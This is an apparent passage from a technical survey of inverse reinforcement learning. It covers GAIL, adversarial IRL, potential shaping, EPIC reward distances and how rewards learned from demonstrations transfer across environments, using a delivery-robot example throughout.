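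In the experiments, 30% of the demonstrated actions were random. The network did about as well as the best earlier methods on an existing benchmark and better on a new one where the features interacted in more complicated ways. Unlike a Gaussian process, a trained network takes the same time to evaluate a state however many demonstrations it learned from. With wider filters, the network could learn spatial features from a raw grid. *Watch This* (2016) applied the same gradient to path planning in cities with sensor measurements as input, and *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) used it to learn to dock a ship.

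### Sampling paths on a real robot

To calculate $\rho_r$, the learner has to solve a planning problem after every change to the reward, and it has to know the dynamics. Neither is realistic for a robot arm that handles fragile objects. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate $Z$ from $M$ sampled paths instead:

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(R(\zeta_j))}{q(\zeta_j)}$$

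$R(\zeta_j)$ is the total reward of path $\zeta_j$, and $q(\zeta_j)$ is the probability that the sampler produces it. Dividing by $q$ corrects for paths that the sampler picks too often or too rarely.

The estimate of $Z$ can be badly wrong if the sampler misses the good paths. Suppose there are 1,000 possible paths, one with a reward of 10 and the rest with 0. The true $Z$ is about 23,000. A sampler that picks 100 paths uniformly misses the good one nine times out of ten, and then the estimate is 1,000. Finn and colleagues therefore use the robot's current policy as the sampler. They alternate between updating the reward from the samples and improving the policy under the new reward, so the samples move towards paths with high reward.

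They tested the method on a PR2 robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot placed a plate gently in a dish rack. (A cost function that they had written by hand made the robot so aggressive that it cracked a plate.) In the other, it poured almonds into a cup that it could locate only through a camera. The table compares guided cost learning with an earlier sampling method, relative entropy IRL:

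| Task and form of the cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning |
|---|---|---|
| Dish rack, neural network | 0% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% |
| Pouring, simpler cost | 0% | 0% |

The simpler cost was the squared length of a linear function of the inputs, so it already included their squares and pairwise products. That was still not flexible enough for this task, at least with the inputs the robot had.

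Finn and colleagues needed strong regularisation because their networks had thousands of weights. One penalty discouraged abrupt changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a path. The other encouraged the cost to fall steadily during a demonstration, assuming that a person makes constant progress towards a goal. This assumption is sensible for pouring almonds but would be wrong for an endless patrol. They also tried to learn the cost directly from image pixels, but the problem was too underdetermined, so they trained a separate network to extract visual features. A decade later, Bajgar and colleagues' QVIRL can learn from raw pixels in Atari games, where every demonstration comes from the same simulated screen.

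### Matching over a class of functions

Feature matching and occupancy matching are both versions of Syed and Schapire's game, with an opponent who picks the reward from some class $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\min_\pi \max_{R \in \mathcal{C}} \; \Big( E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] - E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \Big)$$

The choice of reward function class determines what the learner compares. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* derives this for the two linear classes below, and the same reasoning applies to kernels.

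| Class of rewards | What the learner compares |
|---|---|
| Weighted sums of features, with weights of length at most 1 | The distance between average features |
| Weighted sums with non-negative weights that add up to 1 | The single feature on which it is furthest behind |
| Functions with a limited norm under a kernel | The distance between mean embeddings |
| All functions of state and action | The full occupancy |

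The paper also proves that if IRL can choose any reward function without a penalty, and a planner then finds the best policy for that reward plus a bonus for randomness, the policy has exactly the expert's occupancy. The reward for each state and action is set so that the learner has no incentive to visit that state and take that action more or less often than the expert does.

A larger class of reward functions lets the learner detect more differences between its behavior and the expert's, but it also includes functions that fit chance patterns in the data. For example, suppose an expert visits all 1,024 combinations of ten yes/no features equally often. After 1,000 independent observations, the average of each single feature is typically off by less than two percentage points. But about 38% of the combinations have not appeared at all, and a learner that matched the recorded occupancy exactly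 would avoid them. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* rejects exact matching for this reason.

As a compromise, the method in that paper, GAIL, trains a neural network to estimate whether a state and action came from the learner or the expert. The learner then adjusts its policy to make its behaviour look more like the expert's, and the two steps alternate. With an ideal classifier, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and expert's occupancies, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are equal. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a study of imitation with several agents, still describes GAIL in these terms.

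On the patrol, the classifier has to distinguish policy A (wet carpet and dry tiles) from policy B (wet tiles and dry carpet). If it can use only a weighted sum of wet and carpet, its best prediction is 50% at every spot, so a learner that follows A gets no signal to change. A classifier that can represent the interaction between wet and carpet separates the two policies perfectly.

The paper compares GAIL with direct copying of actions and two linear methods, feature matching and a game-based method like Syed and Schapire's, on nine simulated control tasks. Both linear methods did well on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but they were consistently worse than random actions at controlling a four-legged robot called Ant. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a humanoid, it equalled the expert with every amount of data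 tested, while copying never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Copying needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task. GAIL saves demonstrations but not practice in the simulator, where it needed about as many steps as it had taken to train the expert with the true reward.

These scores measure the policy. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that the GAIL paper deliberately bypasses IRL and does not analyse the learned reward. If the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best classifier outputs 50% everywhere and no longer ranks any behaviour above another. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) concludes that the reward cannot be recovered from such a classifier.

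Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, show how a different classifier avoids this. If the learner can calculate the probability $q(\zeta)$ of its own paths, the classifier can take the form

$$D(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(R(\zeta))/Z}{\exp(R(\zeta))/Z + q(\zeta)}$$

Suppose a less careful owner spends 10% of the patrol on wet carpet and 30% on each of the other spots, and each visit is a one-step path. When the learner matches these shares, $D$ must again be 50% everywhere. This now requires $\exp(R)/Z$ to be 0.1 for wet carpet and 0.3 elsewhere, so the reward is ln 3 (about 1.1) lower for wet carpet than for the other spots. Training this classifier has been proven equivalent to guided cost learning. Later researchers built on this form of the classifier to learn rewards that work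 in other environments.

### Rewards that depend on history

None of these classes helps if the reward depends on something the state does not include. In the mopped-corridor example, a network that takes only the robot's location as input has to give the carpet the same reward on every visit.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* presents a method that learns the missing memory as a reward machine. The designer labels each location, such as "corridor", "carpet" or "other". The machine has a few memory states, a rule for how each label changes the memory, and a reward for each pair of memory state and label. Each demonstrated action comes with the sequence of labels the expert had seen so far. So for any candidate machine, the learner can work out the memory state at that moment, add it to the state and use the usual Boltzmann likelihood.

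With two memory states, three labels and two possible rewards, there are 4,096 candidate combinations of rules and rewards. A third memory state raises this to about 10 million. Averaging the posterior no longer makes sense, because it is unclear what the average of two machines would be. The method instead searches for the most probable machine by simulated annealing, a random search that accepts many bad moves at first and fewer later. Changing one entry at a time often left the search stuck, so each move can change several. The prior favours machines that mostly give no reward and leave their memory unchanged.

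The researchers set β to 50 in all three of their tests. They advise raising β if the chosen machine fits the data badly, and lowering the likelihood's influence during the search so that the search can still move. In one test, lowering the likelihood's influence makes 25,000 recorded steps count for as much as 125 at the end of the search. Here β is more a search setting than an estimate of how carefully the expert chooses.

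| Grid world | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge, after drying off if wet | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bring coffee to the office | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Choose between weak and strong coffee | 1.37 | 2.0 |

As in Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's tests, the learner could beat the expert because only the expert's choices were noisy. The results are good evidence that a learner can infer a simple memory from demonstrations alone. But this learner knew the labels, the number of memory states and the possible reward values in advance, and the tests used the grids in which it had learned. The only earlier method for roughly the same problem would have taken weeks or months with this many candidates, so the researchers did not run it.

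### What flexibility costs

With a more flexible reward function, more rewards fit the same behaviour. For the delivery trips in the first building, a learner could draw rewards at random between −1 and 1 and keep those that lead to the owner's routes in both kinds of weather. If it draws two weights for a linear reward, it keeps about 11% of the draws, and all of them wrongly reward wet wheels. If it draws a separate reward for each of the four combinations of features, it keeps about 25%. These include rewards close to the owner's, but about 36% of the kept draws imply that the owner likes wet carpet and goes round it only because the two extra wet steps on tiles bring even more reward.

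The owner could read a reward made of four numbers and object to it. Nobody can do that with the 16,000 weights of the largest network that Finn and colleagues trained in simulation. A user can look up the reward of particular states, but has to think of the right ones. Some flexible rewards are easier to inspect. FIRL's conjunctions are short logical statements, GPIRL's relevances indicate which features matter, and the language models in Sapora and colleagues' GRACE write the reward as code. A designer who chooses one of these gives up some of the network's flexibility or relies on what the language model learned in training.

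The pouring robot shows that a policy can succeed even when the flexible reward learned with it is a poor basis for training another. The robot succeeded 84.7% of the time with a policy trained alongside the cost, using new samples for each cup position. When Finn and colleagues trained a new policy from scratch on the finished cost, it succeeded only 34% of the time. They found that the learned costs for such tasks tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest that a user can keep the policy and discard the cost. This is enough if the goal is to pour almonds, but it doesn't provide a reward that can be used elsewhere.

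## Why a reward learned in one environment can fail in another

Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that a reward function is inherently more transferable than a policy, because even slightly more noise in the outcomes of actions can make a learned policy useless. But a reward inferred from demonstrations may reflect the environment where the expert gave them (the source) as well as the task, so it can fail in the environment where the learner uses it (the target).

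### Two learned rewards that fail after a change

Suppose the delivery robot stands at an entrance where turning left leads to the desk and turning right leads to a storeroom. The owner's reward is 1 for reaching the desk. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning left has a Q-value of 0.9 and turning right has a Q-value of 0. The learner could instead infer a reward of 0.9 for turning left and 0 for reaching the desk. The Q-values at the entrance are the same, so both rewards predict the same behaviour at every β, and more demonstrations would not distinguish them.

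In a mirrored building, turning left leads to the storeroom. The learned reward is still higher for turning left, so the robot never delivers anything. It does as badly as a robot that copied the owner's actions.

Attaching rewards only to states does not solve the problem. Suppose the robot starts at $s_0$ and can enter corridor $s_1$, which leads to room $G$, or corridor $s_2$, which leads to room $H$. The trip ends after the room. The owner always chooses $s_1$. Perhaps the owner wants the robot to pass through that corridor, with a reward of 1 at $s_1$. Or perhaps the owner wants it to visit the room, with a reward of $1/\gamma$ at $G$. In the target, $s_1$ leads to $H$ and $s_2$ leads to $G$. The Q-values at $s_0$ are:

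| Reward | Source, enter $s_1$ | Source, enter $s_2$ | Target, enter $s_1$ | Target, enter $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at $s_1$ | $\gamma$ | 0 | $\gamma$ | 0 |
| $1/\gamma$ at $G$ | $\gamma$ | 0 | 0 | $\gamma$ |

The two rewards agree completely in the source and recommend opposite choices in the target.

### Potential shaping

Both failures come from the same kind of change to the reward. Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. Potential shaping adds the discounted change in potential to the reward of each step:

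$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a path, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term on the right shrinks to zero as the path gets longer, and it is zero if the task has ended and the final potential is 0. The second term depends only on where the path starts. Every action in a state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and $Q^*(s,a)$ becomes $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. A perfect expert's best actions stay the same, and so do a Boltzmann expert's action probabilities, because $\Phi(s)$ cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same result for the maximum causal entropy expert.

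Shaping can even be useful in the source, because extra reward for progress can speed up learning. It is also harmless in the target if the program computes $\Phi(s')$ from the state that actually follows. The problem arises when the learner stores the shaped reward as a function of the state and action alone. If actions have certain outcomes and $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows, the stored reward is

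$$\hat R(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

Here $T$ is the source's dynamics. When the dynamics change, the stored numbers stay the same, so the added terms no longer cancel.

For the mirrored building, let $\Phi$ be 1 at the desk and 0 elsewhere. Shaping lowers the desk's reward from 1 to 0 and adds 0.9 to the reward for turning left, which gives the reward the learner inferred. A reward of 0.9 for any move that ends at the desk would have worked in both buildings. The same explanation applies to the corridors, with a potential of $-1/\gamma$ at $G$. Because $s_1$ always leads to $G$ in the source environment, a term that depends on the next state appears to depend only on $s_1$.

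### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method to separate the reward from this shaping. They started from the classifier that Finn, Christiano and colleagues had proposed for whole paths, which made training too noisy, and applied it to single steps:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

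Here $\pi$ is the learner's policy. When it matches the expert's policy $\pi_E$, the best classifier outputs 50% everywhere, so $f(s,a) = \ln \pi_E(a \mid s)$. For a maximum causal entropy expert with β = 1, this equals the action's advantage. The advantage is a valid reward in the source environment, but it measures how good each action was there. A learner that maximises it in another environment may repeat the choices the expert made in the source environment.

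Adversarial IRL (AIRL) therefore splits $f$ into a reward and a shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The learner collects paths with its current policy, trains the classifier to distinguish them from the demonstrations, and improves the policy using $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ as the reward. It repeats these steps until the classifier can no longer distinguish the paths from the demonstrations. It then discards $h$ and uses $g$ to plan in the target environment.

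The split works because the expert's advantage has the same form. If actions have certain outcomes and the true reward is $r(s)$, the advantage is $r(s) + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, so $g = r$ and $h = V^*$ is a solution. To see when it is the only one, suppose $g$ and $r$ lead to the same policy. Then there is some function $F$ with

$$g(s) - r(s) + F(s) = \gamma F(s')$$

The left side is the same for every action at $s$, so $F$ must be equal at all the states that can follow $s$. Two states are linked if both can follow the same state in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, which Fu and colleagues call the decomposability condition, then $F$ is constant and $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant.

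The corridors don't meet this condition. The robot can reach $G$ only from $s_1$, which leads nowhere else, so nothing links $G$ to the other states. Letting the robot wait in any state would link them all and also distinguish the two explanations. An owner who values $s_1$ would have the robot wait there and collect the reward repeatedly, while an owner who values $G$ would send it on to $G$.

Fu and colleagues also state that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong as written, because shaping based on the actual next state also works under all dynamics. The claim holds for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If every action at $s$ leads to the same place, an expert with a state-only reward would be indifferent between the actions, so the learned reward must value them equally.

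### Where the guarantee stops

Gleave and Toyer restate the recovery result with stricter assumptions. The true reward must depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic as well as decomposable, and training must reach a global optimum, which AIRL can't guarantee. Determinism matters because random transitions can link states that the expert never chooses between. If the only action at an entrance leads to one of two corridors at random, the corridors are linked, but the expert's behaviour there doesn't show which is better.

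Their example of a failure is a grid on which every action moves the agent to a neighbouring cell. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, each cell leads only to cells of the other colour, so no link connects the two colours. The learned reward could then include a bonus of 0.9 on white cells and a penalty of 1 on black ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty on the next black cell cancels each white bonus, so the error has no effect on an endless patrol. In a target environment where the agent can wait, it can stand on a white cell and collect 0.9 at every step. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks, such as Atari games and the MuJoCo physics simulations, satisfy the condition.

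Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more optimistic about transfer. Instead of decomposability, they require the rank of $P - I$ to be one less than the number of states, where $P$ is the matrix of the expert's probabilities of moving between states. They argue that large random environments satisfy this condition with high probability, and that the reinforcement learning algorithms caused the poor transfer other researchers reported.

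However, the rank condition can't be sufficient in general. Take two states, A and B, where A always leads to B and B always leads to A. Then

$$P - I = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank 1, as required. But the expert has no choices, so every reward fits its behaviour. The condition uses the average over the expert's actions, while demonstrations identify a reward through the differences between actions. The random matrices are also a questionable model of buildings, since without prior information they let any state lead to any other. (Zhang and colleagues report similar results when they include some known obstacles.)

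It may still be useful to train in the source environment with an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's experience, and in the target environment with one that reuses old experience. This combination reportedly improves transfer significantly. If so, some learned rewards appear to fail in the target environment because the algorithm there optimises them poorly.

### The altered maze and the disabled ant

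Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state. When the learned reward depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a new policy trained on it was optimal after the transition probabilities changed. When the learned reward depended on both state and action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage instead, and the new policy was only slightly better than random.

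They then used two simulated control tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going round the left side of a wall in training and the right side in the test. In the second, the four-legged Ant learned to run forwards and was then tested with its two front legs disabled and shrunk. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later repeated both tests. The table combines that paper's scores for AIRL with Fu and colleagues' scores for the other methods; higher is better.

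| What the learner carries over | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, states only | −8.1 | 175.5 |
| AIRL reward, states and actions | −19.3 | 46.1 |
| Reward from a whole-path classifier, states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, rewards that depended on both state and action favoured the point's old path, which the wall now blocked. The healthy ant ran sideways, so the disabled ant had to move differently. With the state-only reward, it turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which a copy of the expert could not have done.

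The learned reward was still much worse than the true one. In Fu and colleagues' test, the ant scored 130.3 with AIRL's state-only reward and 315.5 with the true reward. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated the test and got 175.5, while *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) got 111.7. The advantage over copying is consistent across these tests, though the scores vary.

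The ant test may also have been unusually favourable. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a version of AIRL that reuses old experience, and this version failed to relearn the task with the altered ant. According to the paper, the original test shrank two of the ant's legs but enlarged the other two, which may have made a new gait easier to learn.

Later variants of AIRL reportedly transfer better. The 2018 paper adds a term that rewards keeping many future states within reach, and reports expert-like performance in all five runs. The 2022 paper lets the weight on random behaviour vary from state to state, much like a separate β for each state. Its state-only version scored 298.1 on the ant and −8.8 in the maze, where AIRL scored about the same. Its weighted version of GAIL did better in the maze, although GAIL's classifier is not supposed to yield a transferable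 reward. Success in the maze is therefore weak evidence that a method has recovered the expert's goal.

Restricting the reward to states can also have a drawback. In tests without transfer on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a reward that depended on both states and actions. The comparison does not isolate the cause, but a state-only reward cannot penalize particular actions, such as hard braking, unless the state records them.

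### What different kinds of data leave undetermined

Demonstrations are not the only evidence about a reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* works out which changes to the reward remain possible with unlimited data of various kinds from one environment. Its results cover rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. For the three kinds of noisy data, they assume that the learner knows β:

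| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The full policy of a Boltzmann expert | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible next states without changing the average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths from the start | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable steps |
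| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of paths | The rewards of impossible steps |

Comparisons of short pieces reveal so much because a person can compare a single step with an empty path, which has a total reward of 0. If the person prefers the step with probability $p$, its reward is $\ln(p/(1-p))/\beta$, which leaves no ambiguity from potential shaping. But this formula requires the person's errors to follow the Boltzmann model exactly. If the person never makes a mistake, the comparisons give only an order, and the rewards are less certain.

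Even the last row of the table leaves some rewards needed for transfer undetermined. In the first building, turning left can't lead to the storeroom, so no comparison of possible paths determines the reward for a left turn that leads there. In the mirrored building, every left turn leads to the storeroom.

Moving reward between next states can cause failures after a much smaller change. Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, and neither room matters to the owner. A learned reward of +500 for one room and −500 for the other has the correct average of 0. If the probabilities change to 60% and 40% in the target environment, the average becomes 100. The paper proves more generally that wherever the dynamics differ, a reward that fits the source environment perfectly can have any expected value in the target.

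This proves that some rewards that fit are bad, but a learner need not choose one of them. A prior that favours small rewards would put the most weight on 0 for both rooms. The theorem also requires that the reward can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on states, or on states and actions, this type of change is impossible, though the corridor and the mirrored building show that shaping can still cause failure.

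### Measuring the distance between rewards

Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching the result, which tests the reward in only one environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. An agent trained on either the user's true reward or the learned one goes to A. If A becomes unreachable, the agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, the worst state for the user.

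Their alternative, EPIC, compares two reward functions directly. It first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions drawn from chosen distributions, whatever the dynamics. If shaping raises the reward of a step, the averages fall by the same amount. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so the distance avoids the ambiguity between β and the size of the reward.

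For state-only rewards, the adjusted reward is $\gamma$ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward, so the distance depends only on the correlation between the two lists of state rewards. With equal weight on the five states of the corridor example, the correlation is −0.25 and the distance is 0.79. EPIC detects a difference between the rewards that no demonstration in the source environment could reveal.

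We can compare three rewards for the delivery robot that reproduce the owner's routes in the first building. The distances below give equal weight to the desk and the four combinations of wet or dry wheels and carpet or tiles. In the second building, the way round is one tile longer.

| Learned reward, besides 1 for delivery | Distance from the owner's reward | Wet-day route in the second building |
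|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.1 for wet wheels on carpet | 0.28 | Crosses the carpet (wrong) |
| Penalty of 1,000 for wet wheels on carpet | 0.32 | Goes round (right) |
| Bonus of 0.2 for every step with wet wheels | 0.40 | Goes round (right) |

The closest reward is the only one that fails here. This can happen because the distance summarises disagreement over all the chosen steps, while the robot's route in a given building depends on just a few of them. The rewards could rank differently in other buildings. For example, if the carpet were replaced with tiles, only the bonus for wet wheels would fail.

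What EPIC does provide is an upper limit on the loss. If $R_A$ is the true reward and $R_B$ the learned one, the loss is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

even under dynamics that nobody has seen, provided that the chosen steps include every step the two optimal policies might take. The factor $K$ measures how much less often a step appears in the comparison than in the policies' behaviour. The limit can be very loose. Even with only five states and two actions, $K$ can be as high as 50, which gives a limit of about 1,400 for the penalty of 0.1. The actual loss in the second building is 0.75. The limit mainly shows that the loss disappears as the distance approaches 0. No distance can provide a lower limit for all environments, because in some of them the robot's actions make no difference and every reward does equally well.

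Gleave and colleagues also found in experiments that the EPIC distance predicts how well policies trained on a learned reward perform. But EPIC evaluates rewards on steps that may be impossible in the source environment, and a learned reward can be arbitrary on those steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) therefore uses a model of the dynamics to choose more realistic steps. Its measure did poorly on a point maze, where neighbouring steps had almost equal rewards and noise dominated the comparison. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) finds that EPIC's adjustment can leave some shaping in the reward when the learner has sampled only a few of the possible steps.

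*STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance between two rewards does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. Suppose two rewards both give +100 for heads and −100 for tails on a coin that the robot can't influence. One also gives 1 for a delivery, and the other gives −1. The rewards are almost perfectly correlated, but the robot should make the delivery under one and avoid it under the other. EPIC's limit on the loss still holds, but it grows with the size of the rewards and is too large to be useful here. If the robot could control the coin in the target environment, getting heads would matter most under both rewards, so whether a small distance implies a small relative loss depends on the dynamics.

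Outside benchmarks, there is rarely a true reward to compare a learned reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards that different methods learn and trusting those that form large clusters. Such agreement is reasonable evidence against errors peculiar to one method, but methods that learned from the same demonstrations can share the same ambiguity, so a whole cluster could wrongly reward turning left. Demonstrations from a mirrored building would expose that error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports that actively choosing such environments reduces the number of demonstrations needed.

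## Learning transferable rewards from several environments

Demonstrations from a mirrored building would show that the learned reward is wrong, because the two buildings allow different shaping. Turning left leads to the desk in the first building and to the storeroom in the mirrored one, so shaping that has no effect on the robot's choices in one can change them in the other. If the same owner demonstrates in both, the only errors that can remain in the reward are those that leave behaviour unchanged in both.

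### Two buildings and two equations

Let $x$ be the extra reward for turning left rather than right, and $y$ the extra reward for reaching the desk rather than the storeroom. The owner's true values are $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning left is better than turning right by

$$x + 0.9y = 0.9 \;\text{ (first building)}, \qquad x - 0.9y = -0.9 \;\text{ (mirrored building)}.$$

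A learner that knows β can calculate both gaps by dividing the log-odds of the owner's choices by β. The first equation alone allows $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0$, the learned reward that failed. Adding the two equations gives $2x = 0$, so turning left has no value of its own and $y$ must be 1.

The learner gets an exact answer only because the owner sometimes makes mistakes. A perfect owner would turn left in the first building and right in the mirrored one, which shows only that $y$ is positive and that $x$ lies between $-0.9y$ and $0.9y$. A learner that settled on $x = 0.5$ and $y = 1$ would do well in both buildings. But in a third building, where a right turn leads to the desk 70% of the time and a left turn 30%, the learner would turn left, because the gap is $0.5 - 0.36 = 0.14$.

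A different discount factor can be used instead of a different building. Suppose the owner becomes less patient and discounts by 0.5 instead of 0.9. In the first building, the gap falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A reward for the turn would arrive at once, so discounting would not shrink it. The whole gap must therefore come from the reward at the desk.

### What two environments determine

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains the general principle. If shaping the original reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same new reward, the learner cannot tell the new reward from the original.

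Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, turned this into a theorem. Their expert is the maximum causal entropy expert, and the learner knows its full policy $\pi$, its confidence parameter and the dynamics. For one environment, every reward that fits has the form

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, v(s')$$

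where $v$ can be any function of the state. The policy therefore leaves one free number per state. With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 50 numbers. The policy supplies 40 independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, and 10 remain open.

A second environment gives another formula of this kind for the same reward. The two environments leave an ambiguity whenever there are functions $v_1$ and $v_2$, not both constant, with

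$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s,a,s')\,v_1(s') = v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s,a,s')\,v_2(s')$$

for every state and action. If only constant functions satisfy this, the environments are "value-distinguishing", and the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant. The environments may differ in their dynamics, their discount factors or both.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. When the learner saw only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, it reproduced that policy almost perfectly but got the rewards wrong. When it also saw the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, apart from small numerical errors. The learner had exact policies and dynamics in both cases, so a lack of data did not cause the failure with one policy.

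It is hard to check by hand that no other functions satisfy the condition. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent test that a computer can run. For each action $a$, write the matrices $I - \gamma_1 T_{1,a}$ and $I - \gamma_2 T_{2,a}$ side by side, and stack the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

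$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T_{1,a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T_{2,a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T_{1,a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T_{2,a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $k$ the number of actions. The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, one for each unknown value of $v_1$ and $v_2$. Its rank always falls short by at least one because constant functions satisfy the equations.

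The two mirrored buildings fail this test. With an entrance and two rooms, and a finished trip treated as staying in its room for ever, the rank would have to be 5, but it is 4. Demonstrations from these buildings cannot rule out a bonus in the reward for turning at the entrance, whichever way the robot turns. The robot turns exactly once in each building, so the bonus has no effect on its choices. It would matter in a building where the robot could stay at the entrance and collect the bonus repeatedly. Demonstrations from a third building, where the door on the right is locked and trying it leaves the robot at the entrance, would determine the size of the bonus.

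When only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. It uses a matrix formed by subtracting each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if this matrix has rank $|S| - 1$. In the first building the rank is 1 instead of the required 2, but adding a "wait" action at the entrance raises it to 2. Rolland and colleagues note that this is also the condition for learning a state-only reward from a single expert. Observing experts with two discount factors therefore lets the learner drop the assumption that the reward depends only on the state.

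Cao and colleagues show that a deadline can help in a similar way. At the last step, the expert's choice depends only on the immediate reward and any known final reward. If the trip ended before the robot received anything for reaching a room, an owner who likes left turns would still favour left, while an owner who likes the desk would choose at random. This works only if the reward stays the same throughout the trip, the expert can reach every state at a common time step, and its possible paths are varied enough.

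No number of environments is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something that the agent cannot influence. Rolland and colleagues prove this for variables, such as the weather, that depend only on their own past. A learner could add a bonus for rainy days and still explain the owner's behaviour, because every route collects the same bonus. The bonus is harmless as long as the robot cannot influence the weather in the target environment either.

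Transfer therefore does not require full identification of the reward. A learned reward transfers if every change to it that the source environments cannot rule out leaves the best behaviour in the target unchanged. The bonus for turning meets this requirement in any building where the robot turns exactly once. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which a reward that fits two experts leads to an optimal policy in a third environment. They also show that identification becomes easier if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, since most shaping changes would produce a reward that is not such a sum. But this only helps if the features can express the reward.

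### When two environments are almost alike

The rank of a matrix is a whole number, so the test cannot show that two environments are nearly indistinguishable. Suppose the second building is not mirrored, but one turn in a hundred leads to the wrong room. The gap there is

$$x + 0.9 \times (0.99 - 0.01)\,y = x + 0.882y.$$

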